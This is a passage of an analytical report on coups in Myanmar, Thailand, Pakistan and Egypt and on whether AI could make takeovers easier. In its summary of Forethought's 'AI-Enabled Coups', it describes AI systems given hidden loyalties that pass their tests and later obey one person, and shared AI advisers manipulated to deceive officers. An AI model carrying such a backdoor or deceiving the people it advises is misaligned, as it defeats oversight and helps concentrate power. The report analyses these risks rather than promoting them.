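A government defending against a coup can use the same methods. It could fake a surrender by the coup's leader, or use phone-location records to see which units have actually moved. It can also prepare by giving commanders code words and backup radios, which cost little and need no AI.

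Whoever controls the communications equipment before the coup starts probably has the advantage. In Pakistan, that favours the high command and the ISI over a group of colonels or the elected government. In Egypt and Myanmar, where former commanders are already president, it mostly favours the ruler.

### Myanmar on the morning of 1 February 2021

Myanmar's army staged its coup hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. It had alleged fraud in the November election, which its allied party lost heavily, and the government had refused to postpone the session. Two days before the coup, the army denied that it intended to violate the constitution, and many people thought the danger had passed.

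| Local time | What happened | How |
|---|---|---|
| From about 3 a.m. | Phone and internet connections failed | Soldiers forced operators to switch them off |
| Overnight | The army detained Aung San Suu Kyi, President Win Myint and regional chief ministers | Arrest teams |
| 8 a.m. | Internet connectivity was at 50 percent of normal | The shutdown spread as operators complied |
| Shortly after 8 a.m. | The army declared a one-year state of emergency | A broadcast on its own media |
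| Midday | Connectivity was back to 75 percent | Operators restored some services |

The connectivity figures come from NetBlocks (2021), a group that monitors internet shutdowns. Deccan Herald's *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes soldiers ordering technicians at gunpoint to disconnect the internet and cutting wires without knowing what they were for. Internet Society's *National shutdown* notes that the timing and extent of the outage differed between providers, which suggests that the army had no single switch for the whole network.

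On the first day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, state television went off the air and a satellite provider stopped carrying the BBC and CNN, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Tatmadaw seizes power under state of emergency to rule for a year*. (Tatmadaw is the army's Burmese name.) Global Voices' *What happened in Myanmar on the first day of the coup* (2021) reported that most people learned of the arrests only after communications returned around noon. For several hours the army was almost the only group able to address the whole country, a position Singh's work suggests coup plotters should seek.

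The generals also wanted the takeover to look legal. Under the constitution, the president declares an emergency, so officers told Win Myint to resign, citing ill health. He later testified in court that he had told them he was perfectly well (Euronews, 2021). The army detained him and installed Vice President Myint Swe, a military appointee, who then handed power to the generals. Today the generals could use AI to fake a video of the president resigning. He could expose it later, but a few hours of confusion might give them enough time to take power.

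AI would have made little else about that morning easier. The commander-in-chief led the coup himself, so his officers knew which side the army's leadership was on. The politicians were easy to find because many had come to the capital for the opening of parliament. Naypyidaw's face-matching cameras were already running, but there is no public evidence that the army used them in the arrests. In the first week, the army detained 147 officials, lawmakers and activists, according to VICE's *In pictures how the coup played out in Myanmar*.

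The army found keeping control much harder than taking it. International Crisis Group's *Myanmar’s Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) reports that the blackout closed factories and the entire banking system, forcing the army to restore the internet by early afternoon. The next day, medical workers used Facebook to launch the Civil Disobedience Movement. The army blocked Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram, but people got around the blocks with free VPNs. In March it shut down mobile internet altogether. By one estimate, that and later cuts reduced the number of connections from almost 25 million to about 600,000.

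The shutdown made protests harder to organise, and some of Crisis Group's sources thought the army also wanted to keep news of the violence from its own soldiers. Most soldiers lived on bases, where watching the state television news was often compulsory. Keeping the news from them would help preserve each soldier's belief that the others were still obeying.

The police unit that tracked critics on social media had no technology to match Facebook accounts with home addresses and relied on informers and local government records. International Crisis Group judged that the army's more advanced surveillance tools were largely ineffective against a mass uprising, partly because the army lacked people who could use them widely.

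Myanmar's army would have better equipment for another internet shutdown. In Citizen Lab's *The Architecture of Digital Repression* (2026), Irene Poetranto reports that the military now dominates the telecoms sector and that a 2025 law lets the government block websites and monitor users. But the army already rules the country, so any new coup would probably come from within it. The plotters would then have to take this equipment from the president or win over the people who run it.

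### Why AI might remove the need for followers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of all three groups. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

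They describe three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it passes its tests and later follows that person's orders. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning a political campaign.

Armies might accept these risks because they fear falling behind an enemy, and a war or crisis would leave less time for checks. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand that military machines obey him. Rules for when a machine should disobey are also hard to write, because a machine that always obeys would obey a coup leader, but one that refuses orders too readily is useless in battle.

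A fairly small robot force might be enough to seize a capital, without automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed in barracks. After a coup, strikes would be less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

The argument also fits Singh's theory. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if many officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could use every copy to tell them that the coup had broad support. Each officer might think he was getting independent advice.

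Davidson and colleagues say that all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they wrote, so the absence of AI-enabled coups so far is not evidence against their argument. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### What the four armies have, and what they could buy

| Condition | In the four militaries now | What could change this |
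|---|---|---|
| Forces loyal to one person | No known armed machines that replace soldiers on the ground | Buying autonomous weapons for a guard force |
| Hidden loyalties | No known case, but much imported software they may be unable to inspect | Using AI in command systems |
| Exclusive access to advanced AI | No known access to AI that others lack | A private deal with a foreign government or company |

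Present weapons are far from meeting the first condition. Even the Thai army's advertised AI only helps a drone finish an attack that a person has started. Automatic targeting would also be unusually difficult in a coup because both sides wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles. Image-recognition software could not distinguish a loyal tank from a rebel one, so somebody would have to keep updating the system as units changed sides.

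A more immediate danger is a small, loyal unit with many drones. A few dozen of the Thai army's drone pilots could threaten a government building or block a road. The plotters would still have to recruit those pilots, but a smaller plot is easier to hide. They would also need some soldiers, because drones could not arrest ministers or run a television station.

If these armies imported robot guards, the effect on a coup would depend mainly on who held the command codes. Pakistan's new law puts all three services under the army chief, so he would probably control the machines. In Egypt, a president who distrusted his generals might want to keep the codes in his own office.

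Hidden loyalties are a more realistic worry for an army that imports AI than for one that builds its own, though the loyalty might be to the foreign supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a model's internal workings and training data, but a foreign seller may refuse to share these. An army that downloads an open-weight model gets the model's files but usually not all of its training data. Buying from several companies could reduce the risk, though the officers and contractors who adapt the software at home could still tamper with it.

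Plotters can get some of the same benefit without AI. A technician who removed ten officers' phone numbers from a monitoring system would hide their calls from the ruler without having to train a model to deceive anyone.

The third condition is the furthest from being met, because American and Chinese companies build the most advanced models and none of the four armies is known to have special access to them. Generals can use open-weight models, but so can journalists and a prime minister's staff. The armies have more exclusive control over data. Pakistan's ISI, for example, can read phone records that the opposition cannot, and even an ordinary AI model could make those records more useful for planning arrests.

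### What Thailand's army gained without a coup

Thailand's military began publicly overruling its government before the serious fighting with Cambodia started. In December 2024, the navy's commander rejected a government-approved maritime agreement with Cambodia. Paul Chambers describes in Fulcrum's *Thai-Cambodian Crisis Has Given the Thai Military a Boost* how Lieutenant General Boonsin Padklang, the regional army commander, then contradicted Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra's policy. After landmines injured Thai soldiers in July 2025, Boonsin said there was "no need to wait for orders from the government".

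Some of the army's actions had more civilian approval than this suggests. Chambers treats the army's 7 June restrictions at border crossings as a defeat for civilian control, but Supalak Ganjanakhundee writes in Fulcrum that the National Security Council authorised the military to control the border that day. Chambers has a personal history with the army, which brought charges of insulting the monarchy against him in April 2025, and he left the country. Even so, his account of who gave which orders largely matches Ganjanakhundee's.

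A leaked phone call harmed Prime Minister Paetongtarn more than a fake could have, because the recording was real and she could not deny it. Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen had spoken to her on 15 June, and the Cambodian side recorded her describing Boonsin as an opponent. The Constitutional Court suspended her on 1 July and removed her in August.

When fighting broke out on 24 July, a military-led emergency body directed the response. Civilians negotiated a ceasefire to begin on 28 July, but the shooting stopped only after Thai and Cambodian commanders met the next day. Chambers concludes that a ceasefire will hold only if the army agrees to it. Any ceasefire depends on local commanders to stop firing, but in this case they had also been making policy for months.

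The army was popular as well as powerful. In a June 2025 poll of 1,310 people, 62.5 percent said they most trusted the armed forces to handle the conflict with Cambodia, while 12 percent expressed a high level of trust in the government. The answers about the conflict do not show that Thais wanted the army to govern. When the fighting began, the military promoted the hashtag #CambodiaFiredFirst, and celebrities and influencers joined in. There is no evidence that the military needed AI for this.

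Anutin Charnvirakul, who became prime minister in September 2025, approved more money for the armed forces, though his defence request for the 2027 budget year was 203.4 billion baht (about $6.1 billion), about half a percent less than the previous year's. He demanded savings across the rest of the government. He also gave the defence ministry to a retired general from the army chief's academy class.

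A 2008 law already requires the defence minister to follow the Defence Council's decisions on the military budget, and the council has 23 senior officers and six civilians. Chambers writes in Fulcrum's *Thailand’s Defence Budget* that pleasing the army helps Anutin guard against a coup. If Chambers is right, the army benefits from the threat of a coup without carrying one out.

The army's influence may last as long as the border dispute does. In June 2026 a Prachatai article argued that crossings had stayed shut for more than a year because reopening them would do the government too much political damage. That month the regional army commander was preparing for a possible third round of clashes, according to The Star's *Thai army stresses readiness as Cambodian tanks monitored* (2026).

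### The coup that analysts expected

In mid-2025 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a Coup Coming Soon in Thailand?* suggested that many signs pointed to another army takeover. As before the coups of 2006 and 2014, Thailand had a government linked to the Shinawatra family, a dispute with Cambodia and nationalist protests in Bangkok. The defence minister had said that nobody could rule out another coup.

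The same article gave good reason to doubt the warning. A military source had told AFP that tanks in the streets were unnecessary because the courts or the election commission could carry out a "silent coup". Greg Raymond, a specialist on Thailand, pointed out that coup leaders would have to write an interim constitution, then a permanent one, and finally hold an election. The analyst replied that foreign governments now cared less about human rights, so a junta might skip these steps.

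No coup had followed by early December 2026. The courts had removed the prime minister, and the conservative Bhumjaithai party had won an election. Pongsudhirak, in *Thailand's Royalist Right Turn*, describes this as the old guard's return to power. Voters chose the winner and the leaked call came from Cambodia, so calling it a military takeover would be too simple. But the army got much of what it could have wanted from a coup without having to govern.

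The arrangement depends partly on individuals. The army chief, General Pana Klaeoplodtuk, must retire by 30 September 2027, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand. His successor might ask for more, or a future government might offer less. Pakistan's generals have also gained power by changing the law, so they have less need for a coup.

### How many people does a takeover need?

Davidson and colleagues are right that people who can refuse orders limit what a coup leader can do. The main disagreement is over how many of them AI could replace. Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, so software can already do some of the work of repression. A ruler who needed fewer police, guards and censors would have fewer people to persuade or pay.

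But a takeover also has to last. Myanmar's generals seized the government in a morning, and more than five years later they still did not control most of the country. They had too few willing soldiers, and many teachers, doctors and officials refused to work for them. To solve that problem with AI, an army would need machines that could hold villages and treat patients, as well as software that could write propaganda. It would also need power stations and data centres that its opponents could not shut down.

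For now, the evidence suggests that armies still depend on people. Myanmar's army has conscripted tens of thousands of men while expanding its drone fleet, and Thailand's generals have found it easier to work with an elected government than to replace it. This could change if autonomous weapons became cheap enough to import in large numbers.

The clearest sign of such a change would be an army using armed machines to guard a capital with only a handful of operators, especially if they took orders from one office outside the normal chain of command. A coup in which units moved on forged orders would show that AI could also reduce the need for recruits who knew about the plot. Another sign would be a junta breaking a long strike by using software to do the strikers' work.

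Other events would count against the argument. Forged orders might fail because officers routinely check suspicious ones by phone or in person. Drone crews might refuse to attack their own side. Armies might buy autonomous weapons and still need as many conscripts to hold territory. Generals with such weapons might keep bargaining with judges, kings and political parties, which would suggest they still needed other people's consent.
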